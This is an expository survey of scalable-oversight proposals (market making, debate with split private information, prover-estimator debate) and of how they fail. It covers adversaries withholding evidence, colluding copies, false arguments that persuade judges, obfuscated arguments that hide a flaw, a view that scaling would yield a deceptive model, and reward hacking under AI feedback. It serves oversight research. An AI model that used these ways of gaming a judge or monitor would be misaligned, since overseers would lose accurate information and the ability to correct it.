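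A larger gap for an overseer whose agents hold different files is that the theorem is about a computation, which involves no private information. Anyone with enough computing power could run the program and find the answer. The theorem describes how a judge with limited powers of inference can rely on a stronger model, but it gives no reason to expect agents to reveal what only they know.

### How a wrong answer can survive

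In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, a reader pointed out that citing M's predictions means trusting answers nobody has checked. Wrong answers could then support each other. For example, M could predict that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2, and that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8. A judge would notice this with small numbers, but might not with equations too long to check. Without such citations, though, adding a thousand numbers two at a time would take about a thousand arguments, compared with roughly ten in a debate.

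Hubinger replied that the judge could, in principle, always require each argument to rest on simpler questions. Another reader expected correct answers to spread from simple cases to harder ones, since a direct calculation is more convincing than a roundabout one. But outside mathematics, it is often unclear which of two questions is simpler. Hubinger agreed that experiments would help determine how serious the problem is.

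A second objection is that the adversary earns nothing once M is always right. Suppose a single fact would move the judge from 0.5 to 1. If the adversary always reveals it, M learns to predict 1 from the start, and the adversary's reward disappears. If the adversary reveals it only half the time, M's best opening prediction is 0.75. The adversary earns 0.25 for revealing the fact, which moves M's prediction to 1, and 0.25 for withholding it, which moves M's prediction to 0.5. The overseer gets an opening prediction of 0.75 when the evidence supports 1.

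Hubinger answered that this adversary isn't myopic in the required sense, because it takes into account how its own habits shape M's training. A properly myopic adversary would treat M as fixed and choose the text that moves it most. The reader doubted that the training would produce such an adversary. Hubinger acknowledged that getting one would require an extra constraint during training, and that nobody knew whether the constraints proposed so far would work.

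Settled predictions can also reflect persuasion rather than truth. The adversary might convince the judge that a list of a hundred numbers totals 2,500, when the total is about 1,000, by choosing two of the largest numbers and claiming to have picked them at random. Hubinger expected a later text to expose the trick, but the judge would have to find the correction more convincing than the trick. The proposal acknowledges that some false arguments may still convince the judge after every counterargument. One commenter imagined a text that gets the judge to run out of the room, in which case M's prediction would be stable because the judge had stopped reading.

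Some questions might take the judge much longer to think through than anything in M's training. A commenter gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. On such a question, M might predict the judge's opinion after a fixed number of rounds instead of the one they would eventually settle on. Hubinger said that M's behavior would depend on how neural networks generalize, and thought that simply scaling up current methods would probably produce a deceptive model.

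### The XOR test

Suppose the answer is the XOR of two fair bits, each recorded in a different file. Neither M nor the judge has seen the files, so both start at 0.5, and the judge can verify any bit that an adversary prints. An adversary earns nothing for a text with only one bit, because M stays at 0.5, but earns 0.5 for a text with both, because M moves to 0 or 1. An adversary that has read both files therefore prints both bits in its first text, even if it is myopic.

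Real evidence takes up more space than a bit, and each half might be a series of ledger entries that fills a whole text. A myopic adversary then has no reason to print the first half, because the reward would come only on the next turn. If the answer depends on the parity of ten pieces, a text with room for nine is no better than a text with room for one.

If two adversaries have each read one file, longer texts don't help. The first to print its bit earns nothing, as with traders who have a notice board, and the second then earns 0.5. Even if one of them did print its bit, M's prediction wouldn't move, and an overseer who stops when that happens would end the process before the other could respond.

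Another option is to pay for the distance between M's first and last predictions. The table shows how this changes the incentives.

| Who knows the bits | Payment | Room in each text | What the adversaries have reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversary knows both | For each text | Two bits | Print both at once |
| One adversary knows both | For each text | One bit | Nothing |
| One adversary knows both | For the total distance at the end | One bit | Print one, then the other |
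| Two adversaries know one each | For each text | Any amount | Nothing, unless the other has already printed its bit |
| Two adversaries know one each | For the total distance, to both | Any amount | Print if they expect the other to |

Rewarding the adversaries at the end brings out both halves of an XOR when there is one adversary and makes this possible when there are two. But the adversaries then have to take later steps into account, which Hubinger wanted to rule out. A reward at the end also gives them a new reason to withhold contrary evidence. In the example with two positive and two negative test results, a single adversary rewarded for the total distance M moves would print only the positive ones. That would leave M at 0.94 and give a reward of 0.44, while printing all four would give none. A myopic adversary rewarded for each text would have printed the negative results on its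 next turn.

The results in the table depend on M not having seen the bits before they are printed. An adversary is rewarded for changing M's prediction of the judge's final judgment. If M had read both files and learned that the second bit always follows the first, its prediction would move to the answer as soon as the first bit appeared, so printing that bit would earn 0.5. Printing the second bit would earn nothing, so the adversary might stop printing it, and M's prediction would then be wrong. But an overseer who divides up the files because no single model can read them all doesn't have such an M, and can't discard the adversaries after training, because M needs them to supply the contents of the files.

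Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making to any kind of decision and reward each piece of information in hindsight. Copies of a model take turns adding information until none predicts that adding more would increase its reward. The evaluator then uses everything revealed to judge how much each piece improved the decision when it was added.

This helps with the paper's example of a seller whose first fact raises the buyer's estimate from 10% to 40%, and whose second would lower it to 20%. If a later copy reveals the second fact, then under the logarithmic rule the first fact alone scores −0.05 in hindsight and the correction scores 0.09. Revealing both at once scores 0.04, so the first copy scores higher by including the correction. The paper proves that, in equilibrium, the first copy gives the most valuable information that later copies can't profitably challenge, and the later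 copies add nothing.

Hindsight doesn't help with the XOR, because the first bit left the estimate at 0.5. Its contribution is therefore zero, however useful it later turns out to be, and the second bit is credited with the full 0.69. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh avoid this problem by assuming that all the copies have the same information, so the first can reveal both bits. They also note that the number of copies must stay open-ended, because a fixed group might collude to raise its total reward.

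Even when information is shared, a wrong decision can stand if defending the right one takes too much effort. In one of the paper's examples, an argument for the better option takes little effort to make, but so does a misleading reply that favors the worse one. Answering that reply would take 100 units of effort, far more than the decision is worth. The first copy therefore doesn't argue for the better option, and the evaluator keeps the worse one.

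### Tests with language models

Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a small version of the method with openly available language models. The models could play both roles, but Holmes didn't train them for those roles with reinforcement learning or test whether the method led to better answers.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy in *From Competition to Coordination*. They prompted the same language model to play both M and the adversary, which they call the trader. M gives a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. The trader, instructed not to make anything up, writes one sentence meant to shift that number as much as possible, and M judges again. The process ends after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three numbers are within 0.2 of each other.

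The researchers tested 16 models on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and moral intuitions and fairness (two parts of ETHICS). The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from M's first judgment to its last.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
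|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

Results varied widely around the averages. Qwen 14B gained 20 points on the justice questions, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and task. Gho and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models benefit most, because small ones reason too poorly and large ones have less room to improve. But Llama 70B, the largest Llama model they tested, gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, far more than the smaller Llama models. The paper also reports accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting point.

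In every task, both roles saw the same question and neither had private information. There was also no separate judge, since M's last judgment counted as the result. The gains therefore show that a model can sometimes correct itself after a challenge. Some of the improvement may have come from answering the question again, because comparing M's last judgment with its first doesn't separate that from the effect of the trader's arguments.

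The stopping rule could also end the process too early when information is split. Suppose the answer were the parity of three fair bits and each sentence revealed one. M would predict 0.5 at the start and after each of the first two sentences. Because those three predictions are identical, the process would stop before the third bit was revealed, even with an honest trader that would have revealed all three.

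*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) lists market making among the existing proposals, but its experiments cover only debate and simpler protocols with at most one agent. It compares what an agent would earn by arguing for the true answer and for the false one. The difference would be zero for an agent that knows only one bit of an XOR and faces a judge who believes only what can be verified.

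In 2026, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh released software for a related market in which a buyer's language model inspects information before paying for it and can buy further information to help judge what is on offer. In their example, a buyer chooses between rice, raw legumes and boiled legumes. One seller warns that legumes are toxic, and another explains that boiling removes the toxins. A simpler design would use the second fact only to decide whether to buy the first, and then drop it, so the buyer would settle for rice. Their design keeps both facts until the final choice, so the buyer picks the healthier boiled legumes. The paper proves that a perfectly rational buyer would prefer this design in advance to any other that uses only purchased information, but it doesn't test how well language models choose with it.

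## What can a debate bring out when the debaters know different things?

In market making, an adversary that knows one input to an XOR earns nothing by revealing it. A debate adds an opponent who gains from any weakness in an agent's case, and this pressure might bring out the missing input, depending on the rules about staying silent. The main theoretical result about debate doesn't address this because it assumes that each of the two agents could find every relevant fact alone.

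### Debaters who know everything

In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents take turns arguing for their answers and a judge picks the winner. The agents choose their own answers, which may be the same. The overseer needs the debates only for training and can afterwards rely on an agent's opening answer.

Suppose two debaters are advising a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, weather and many other points, but the debate follows a single line of argument. If both debaters argue well, each attacks where the other is weakest, so the outcome of that line is also evidence about the lines they didn't argue.

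Irving and colleagues use complexity classes to describe which questions debate could settle. Their judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the number of statements in the debate can also grow polynomially, there are judging rules that lead optimal debaters to the right answer to any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check a single agent's answer can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

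For example, a judge who can test one number at a time could find out how many primes have at most a hundred digits. Alice states the total and how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 330 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

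The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so Alice needs only Bob's objections. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduced the computing power required by designing protocols in which an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, where the original might take exponentially many. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the PSPACE result but argues that research on oversight should center on learning. Neither change deals with facts that only one debater knows.

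In the original paper's experiment, too, only the judge lacks information. Both debaters see a handwritten digit and take turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier. The classifier identifies 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar choose the pixels, the honest one wins 88.9% of the time.

Even fully informed debaters can fail on an XOR if they can only reveal facts. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a game in which each debater reveals one fact per turn. Suppose the answer is the parity (XOR) of ten fair bits and each debater has nine turns. The debaters could reveal all ten bits if they worked together, but one debater alone can reveal only nine, and the other can spend all its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge's estimate then stays at 0.5, so the debaters' best answer is 0.5,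 which is always wrong because the parity is either 0 or 1.

Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order in which the debaters speak and distrusting the debate if the swap changes the outcome much. The parity debate passes that test, since the judge's probability stays at 0.5 in either order.

Debaters can do much better if they can also make claims. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyze cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. For the parity of a thousand bits, Alice would write down the running parity after each bit. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob points to one. The judge reads about ten binary digits to learn which step Bob means, and three more to check it. But Bob can find the faulty step only because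 he sees the same thousand bits. If Alice alone holds half of them, he can't tell whether she has reported them correctly.

### One bit each

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two fair, independent bits. Alice argues that the XOR of the bits is 1, and Bob argues that it is 0. Each can show their bit or hide it, but cannot fake it. Alice decides first, and Bob decides after seeing what she did. The judge, who knows these rules, then assigns a probability to each answer. Each debater's score is the probability assigned to their answer.

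If Alice shows her bit, Bob can work out the XOR of their two bits. He shows his own bit if the XOR is 0, because that wins him the debate, and hides it if the XOR is 1. If he hides it, the judge can infer that the XOR is 1, so the judge gets the right answer in both cases, unlike a market that only takes estimates.

Alice, however, gains nothing by starting. Given what she knows, the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If she shows her bit, the judge learns the answer, which favors her half the time, so her expected score is 0.5. If she hides it, the judge's estimate stays at 0.5 whatever Bob does, so she also scores 0.5. Showing and hiding are both equilibria. If showing the bit has any drawback, such as using up a turn, hiding it is the only equilibrium.

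The debaters have a way to reveal their bits, so the problem is a lack of reward rather than early rest. Unlike traders with a notice board, though, debaters gain nothing by waiting, because their expected score is 0.5 in either position.

The result is worse if the judge infers nothing from a debater's silence. Suppose Alice shows her bit and Bob keeps quiet because the XOR is 1. The judge has seen only one bit and stays at 0.5. Alice then scores 0 when the XOR is 0 and only 0.5 when it is 1.

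| Alice's choice | How the judge treats Bob's silence | Judge's final probability for the right answer | Alice's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides her bit | Either way | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shows her bit | As an admission | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shows her bit | As no information | 1 if the XOR is 0, 0.5 if it is 1 | 0.25 |

Here the judge's limited inference creates a new incentive problem, because Alice now loses by revealing her bit even if showing it takes no effort. Kovařík and Carey's judge also ignores that debaters select their evidence strategically.

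A slight bias in the bits helps, as it does in a market. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, the XOR is 1 with probability 0.48. When Alice holds a 0, she puts that probability at 0.6, so she would rather have the judge learn the truth than stay at 0.48. She shows her bit as long as the penalty for showing it is less than 0.12. When she holds a 1, she prefers to hide it, but a judge who knows that she would have shown a 0 can infer that she holds a 1. With more bits, this advantage shrinks as quickly as in a market.

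The difficulty comes from dividing the bits between the debaters. A single adviser that held both bits would let the judge find the answer, even if it wanted the judge to say 1. It would show both bits whenever their XOR was 1, so the judge could infer from its silence that the XOR was 0. Two opposed debaters with one bit each can therefore tell the judge less than one biased adviser with both.

When disclosing evidence is costly, adding a debater can also do harm on easier questions. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies biased senders whose signals are independent given the answer. Suppose a sender has mildly favorable evidence and must pay to disclose it. If the sender says nothing, the receiver will be more pessimistic than the sender is. But the sender expects another sender's evidence to correct some of that pessimism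 on average, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure. Each sender therefore discloses less when the other discloses more, and the receiver can end up worse off with two senders than with one, even if the two have opposite biases.

### Claims the judge cannot check

All of this assumes that a debater can prove which bit it holds. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Debate is also useless if Alice and Bob can only say what their bits are and Bob speaks second. After hearing Alice's bit, he claims whichever bit would make the XOR 0, whatever he holds, so the judge learns nothing from him and stays at 0.5.

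Having the debaters speak at the same time removes this problem in the exact XOR, because neither knows which lie would help. If Bob tells the truth and the judge believes both of them, Alice wins half the time whether she lies or not. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but there is also what economists call a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the debaters say anything at all and the judge ignores them. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses this second equilibrium to show that competition between debaters does not by itself guarantee any improvement in the judge's accuracy.

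The honest equilibrium is also fragile. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, Alice does best to claim a 0 every time, because the judge will then probably hear a 1 from Bob and conclude that the XOR is 1. For the same reason, Bob always claims a 1. The judge hears the same two claims in every debate and has to ignore them. Biased bits allow a market to work and give debaters a reason to show bits they can prove, but they also encourage debaters to lie when they can't prove what their bits are.

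Experts with milder disagreements do better. In McGee and Yang (2013), *Cheap talk with two senders and complementary information*, a chief executive must choose the size of a factory. The best size is demand multiplied by production efficiency. One manager knows the demand and another knows the efficiency, and each wants a factory that is larger or smaller than the best size by a fixed amount. They report at the same time, and the executive cannot check their reports.

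In the most informative equilibrium, each manager reveals only a range, which is narrower when the managers' biases are smaller. Each manager is also more precise when the other is. The executive multiplies their numbers, so the effect of one manager's exaggeration is harder to predict when the other reveals more, and a manager who dislikes large errors then exaggerates less. In McGee and Yang's formulas, a manager's effective bias falls by a quarter if the other goes from revealing nothing to revealing everything. Whether the managers' biases point in the same direction makes no difference. Unlike debaters who care only about winning, though, both managers want the factory to be roughly the right size.

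### When competition is sure to help

Many people expect rivals to reveal more than partners would, and this belief underlies adversarial trials and the protection of a free press. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) identify the conditions under which it is true regardless of what the rivals want in *Competition in Persuasion*. They compare what rivals reveal when each pursues its own interest with what they would reveal if they colluded to maximize their total payoff.

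In one of their examples, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either reveal which patients its own drug suits or reveal nothing. The table shows the percentage of patients who buy from each company.

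| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals its results |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | 25 and 25 | 40 and 20 |
| **Company 1 reveals its results** | 20 and 40 | 34 and 34 |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so when they compete, patients get no information. If the companies colluded, both would reveal their results. If each could publish results about the other's drug, it would have an incentive to do so, and all the results could come out even though the companies compete.

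Gentzkow and Kamenica call a situation *Blackwell-connected* if, whatever the others reveal, each sender can move alone to any more informative outcome that the senders could achieve together. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for collusion never to be more informative than competition, whatever the senders' preferences. If collusion led to a more informative outcome, at least one sender would prefer that outcome, because collusion raises the total payoff. That sender could bring it about alone, so the less informative outcome would not be an equilibrium.

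The condition fails when each debater knows one bit and neither bit is public, because the debaters could reveal both bits together but neither can do it alone. Gentzkow and Kamenica give a similar example with two facts. Every sender would most like the public to know both, but would rather it knew neither than only one. If any sender can reveal both facts, both become public. If each can reveal at most one, there is an equilibrium in which nobody reveals anything, even though the senders all want the same thing.

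If the condition fails, competition can reduce information for some preferences, but it doesn't have to. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the debate between Alice and Bob, because it assumes that senders choose what to reveal simultaneously, at no cost and before they have any private information. In a zero-sum debate, the debaters' total payoff is also always the same, so there is no single best collusive outcome to compare competition with.

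An older result by Milgrom and Roberts, which Gentzkow and Kamenica cite, is closer to debate. If senders can prove what they know, and in every state of the world some sender wants that state known, then the senders reveal everything in the only equilibrium. A debate between "yes" and "no" seems to fit, since one side always benefits from the truth. When each debater holds half of an XOR, one side still benefits, but that debater doesn't know the truth favors its side and couldn't prove it alone.

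### What differing knowledge is worth

The debaters are often two copies of one model. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage because copies are evenly matched. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) argues that using copies also removes debate's advantage over feedback from a single model.

Young represents what a model knows as a set of directions in a space of possible outputs. The judge's standard is another direction, of length 1, and a model's best score is the length of the part of the standard that its own directions cover. Let K be the score of the better model and η (eta) the length of the part that only the other model adds. The gain from debate over the better model alone is then

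√(K² + η²) − K.

If the two models know the same things, η and the gain are both 0. If K is 0.8, a small difference in knowledge (η = 0.1) adds only 0.006 to the score, while a larger one (η = 0.6) adds 0.2. Young concludes that a second model is rarely worth adding when it knows little that the first does not, and essential when it alone has most of the relevant knowledge.

The formula measures what pooling the debaters' knowledge would be worth, because Young assumes that debaters at equilibrium can reach any output that combines their knowledge. Young also assumes that the judge's score is linear, so each piece of knowledge contributes separately. Under that assumption, each new debater with the same amount of new knowledge adds less than the one before. With parity, by contrast, only the last debater adds anything.

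Young drops linearity to consider an output that needs a contribution from both models and scores 0 if either is missing. Alice proposes her part, Bob adds his, and the combined output scores above 0. This proves that a successful sequence of moves exists, but it doesn't show that Bob has a reason to add his part.

Another game in the paper shows how incentives can keep debaters from contributing what they know. The output scores 1 if both debaters contribute their private knowledge, 0.6 if both play safe, and 0.2 if only one contributes. Each debater receives this score, plus a bonus if it plays safe and argues for its own position. With a bonus of 0.3, Alice gets 1 by contributing and 0.9 by playing safe, so she contributes, and Bob then does too. With a bonus of 0.5, playing safe earns her 1.1, so she plays safe and so does Bob, although he would have contributed if she had. Alice stops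 contributing once the bonus exceeds 0.4, the difference between the score when both contribute and the score when both play safe.

Even this game encourages sharing more than the original form of debate does, because both debaters benefit from a good joint output. Without that shared benefit, as in a zero-sum debate, a small disadvantage is enough to keep Alice from showing her bit. Young suggests that combining knowledge may require weaker competition than oversight does, or may require cooperation instead.

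Debaters with different knowledge are most clearly useful when each piece of evidence changes the judge's belief on its own. Suppose Alice and Bob have each run one of the earlier 80% tests for a hidden flaw. Alice argues that the flaw exists and Bob argues that it doesn't. Alice shows her result only if it is positive, and Bob shows his only if it is negative, so the judge can infer a hidden result from a debater's silence. If both tests are positive, the judge's probability that the flaw exists rises to 0.94, whereas an adviser with one positive test could raise it only to 0.8. Each debater gains by showing a favorable result, so they will still show it if the effort required is small enough.

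Debate can help even when the debaters don't have different knowledge. Young assumes a judge who scores every output perfectly, so a critic has no errors to catch. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model by having it debate itself. The judge's accuracy held up over many training steps, but it collapsed when the model trained on AI feedback without an opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found gains on tasks where the judge could see everything, provided that the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. These debates helped the judge use information it already had, which is a different task from collecting information held by separate agents. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) cautions that even when debaters have read a text the judge hasn't, a debater's win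 doesn't show that the judge has extracted everything the debaters know.

### Making silence count against a debater

A judge can demand to see a bit that doesn't affect anyone's estimate, whereas an overseer can't make a price depend on it. Suppose the judge announces that Alice will lose unless she shows her bit, and that once she has, Bob will lose unless he shows a bit that makes the XOR 0. Alice then has an expected payoff of 0.5 if she shows her bit and 0 if she hides it, so she shows it if doing so costs less than 0.5. Bob shows his whenever it wins him the debate. The judge always gets the right answer, and silence is no longer an equilibrium.

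Irving and colleagues use a similar rule in a game where two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice claims that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't, the judge can take her claim as true. Alice can make the claim without revealing a pixel because the threat of exposure is enough to keep her honest.

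Cross-examination can work this way on split bits too. Suppose Alice must state both her bit and Bob's, which she hasn't seen, and the XOR of the bits she states must be 1. Bob can refute her by showing his bit or by demanding to see hers. If Alice holds a 0, she says that she has a 0 and Bob has a 1. She wins if Bob does have a 1, because he can't refute her, but if he has a 0, he shows it and wins. Because Alice has to guess Bob's bit, he now has a reason to correct her when she is wrong.

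There must be a real chance that Alice will have to show her bit. If nobody ever checked it, she would win half of her debates whether or not she told the truth about it, and the result would carry no information about the XOR. Occasional checks are enough to make honesty her best choice, because she loses whenever a check exposes a lie.

Kartik and colleagues found a related benefit in a model where concealing evidence is penalized. Each sender discloses more as the other discloses more, so an additional sender always helps the receiver. The model excludes the XOR case because it assumes the senders' signals are independent given the answer, but the contrast with disclosure costs suggests why a judge might prefer penalizing silence to allowing it freely.

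Such penalties work best when the judge knows what each debater holds. Suppose Bob has only an 80% chance of holding his bit and can't prove that he lacks it. If Bob stays silent after Alice shows hers, either the XOR is 1 or he has nothing to show. The judge should then put the probability that the XOR is 1 at 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A judge who always ruled against Bob when he stayed silent would be wrong in one out of six such debates.

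*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) considers judges who must choose between two debaters when neither debater can see which arguments the other has. One rule ranks all possible arguments at random and picks the debater who presents the higher-ranked one. If the side that should win has nine times as many arguments as the other, and they share none, the other side has the highest-ranked argument only a tenth of the time. The error rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to this ratio, and no rule can guarantee a faster decline in general. When each side holds one bit, however, counting arguments is no better than tossing a coin.

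The judge also has to know what to ask for. Alice can make a claim about Bob's bit because the question names both bits. An agent that has read one of a company's thousand files may not know that another file contains a matching ledger entry, and its opponent may not recognize the entry as relevant. Cross-examination also requires someone to find the faulty step in a false case. This fails for obfuscated arguments, where the error lies among more steps than either debater can check.

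## What happens when an answer rests on many steps that no debater can check together?

A debate can fail even when both debaters have seen all the evidence, because finding a faulty step may take more computation than either can manage. In a long argument, there may be no agent who knows where the flaw is, unlike in the XOR of two bits, where another agent holds the missing bit. The debate then fails because of limited inference.

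### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the error. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor, is prime. Bob says it isn't, and cites a standard test that can show this quickly without finding any factors. Alice says it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number. He can only say that either one might be false. Alice can likewise say that any step in the proof that his test works might be false. A judge might still side with Bob after learning that factoring is much harder than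 checking a proof, so Barnes and Christiano offer the example only as an illustration.

A debater can also build such an argument in formal logic. Suppose Alice is defending a false claim F. She picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then argues for A and for "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. She can split each of them in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random will find it sound 99.9% of the time.

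Barnes and Christiano found this problem in debates between people about physics questions. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong. New rules dealt with evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but not with obfuscated arguments. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could make such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

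Honest arguments could look much like dishonest ones. One honest argument had about 30 subclaims when less than half of it was filled in. At its endpoints, the two sides' probabilities were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favor the honest side. The evidence consists of worked examples and doesn't include success rates. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

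Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if there were one. The argument must either be short or be so robust that many steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong.

### Writing out every step

One way around the problem is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. Alice must write down every step, and Bob cross-examines her on this record. He carries out the same instructions, so he can name the first wrong step for a human to judge. Because a person must be able to judge each step directly, Alice can't hide a flaw behind claims that nobody can evaluate.

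People often disagree about such judgments, so in a second version Alice states probabilities. Suppose she is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out, claiming that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the overseer asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors can add up in this version, and a number K limits by how much. If no judgment's probability shifts by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K times that amount. If the answer is the parity of 100 judgments, K is about 100. The number of human judgments needed grows with K² but doesn't otherwise grow with the length of the argument. Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol come to about 20 million ratings, so the theorem establishes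 the growth rate but doesn't show that the protocol is practical.

Alice's workload is another limit, because to defend a large program she would have to document how and why every part of it works. An AI may also reach an answer in a way that would take too long to write out step by step.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice break a claim into subclaims without writing out everything beneath them. Bob no longer has to find her mistake. He only has to give probabilities, and Alice has to find a mistake in those. A debate goes as follows:

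1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims, and an agreed rule determines how their answers combine.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on the answers to earlier subclaims. A random draw with these probabilities settles each subclaim in turn.
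4. The rule turns the drawn answers into a result for the claim, either 1 or 0. If Alice said "too low", she gains the result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she gains the reverse, and if she said "about right", she gains nothing. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that as the new claim. In the last round, a human's judgment replaces the random draw.

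Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.6. If Alice said "too high", she gains on average 0.3 times the round's weight, which grows by a fixed factor each round. She also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

In the RSA-2048 example, Bob gives "the number is prime" a probability of 0. He gives "no factor below X" a probability of 0.5 and, if that turns out true, gives "no factor above X" a probability of 0. At least one of these subclaims is always false, which agrees with the 0 he gave the whole claim. To profit, Alice would have to say which of his probabilities is too high or too low, but she knows no more than he does about where the factors are, so her average gain is close to zero.

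Suppose that Alice's claim is true and Bob gives it 0.1. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply that the claim is true, they contradict his 0.1, and Alice gains from having said "too low". Otherwise, he must be wrong about some subclaim, and she picks that one. Bob eventually has to contradict himself or face the human judge. Later rounds carry more weight, so Alice's gain can then outweigh all her earlier losses.

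Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can hold down her average gain from wrong answers using computing power that is limited relative to hers. But Bob has to track every combination of answers, so his computation grows at least as fast as 2²ᵍ, where g is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is about a million for ten subclaims and more than 10⁶⁰ for a hundred. The procedure that the proof uses to construct Bob also needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find him some other way.

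### Arguments that hang on every step

An honest Alice can win only if a large error about the claim forces Bob into a large error about some subclaim. Suppose a claim is true because 100 subclaims are all true. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a probability of 0.99, which is consistent and off by only 0.01. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument, so the two cases look alike. Alice can't profit in either, so she has no reward for making a true argument that is fragile in this way.

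The *stability* condition rules out such arguments. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if the claim comes out wrong with probability at most ρε whenever Bob's overall probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth. This must hold however his errors are correlated. The smallest ρ that works is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the rule that combines the subclaims.

Under this condition, training rewards honesty. If Alice can answer every subclaim on 99% of questions, and the breakdown is stable on 99%, the proof shows that she answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly once training reaches equilibrium. At that equilibrium, Bob has adapted to Alice's strategy, so training would update Bob several times for each update to Alice. If the breakdown is not stable, Bob can still keep a dishonest Alice from gaining on average, but an honest Alice may be unable to establish the truth.

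Parity is the hardest case for this condition, because changing any single subclaim changes the answer. With 100 subclaims, ρ is 100. Suppose a judge is right about each subclaim 99% of the time, independently of the others. The judge gets the parity right when the number of mistakes is even, which has probability (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, or about 57%. The judge is much less likely to be wrong about a conclusion that many redundant subclaims support.

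| How the subclaims settle the answer | ρ | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 100 subclaims | 100 | 57% |
| All 100 must be true, and they are | 100 | 37% |
| Majority of 99, of which 50 are true | 50 | 73% |
| Majority of 99, of which 66 are true | About 4 | Over 99.99% |

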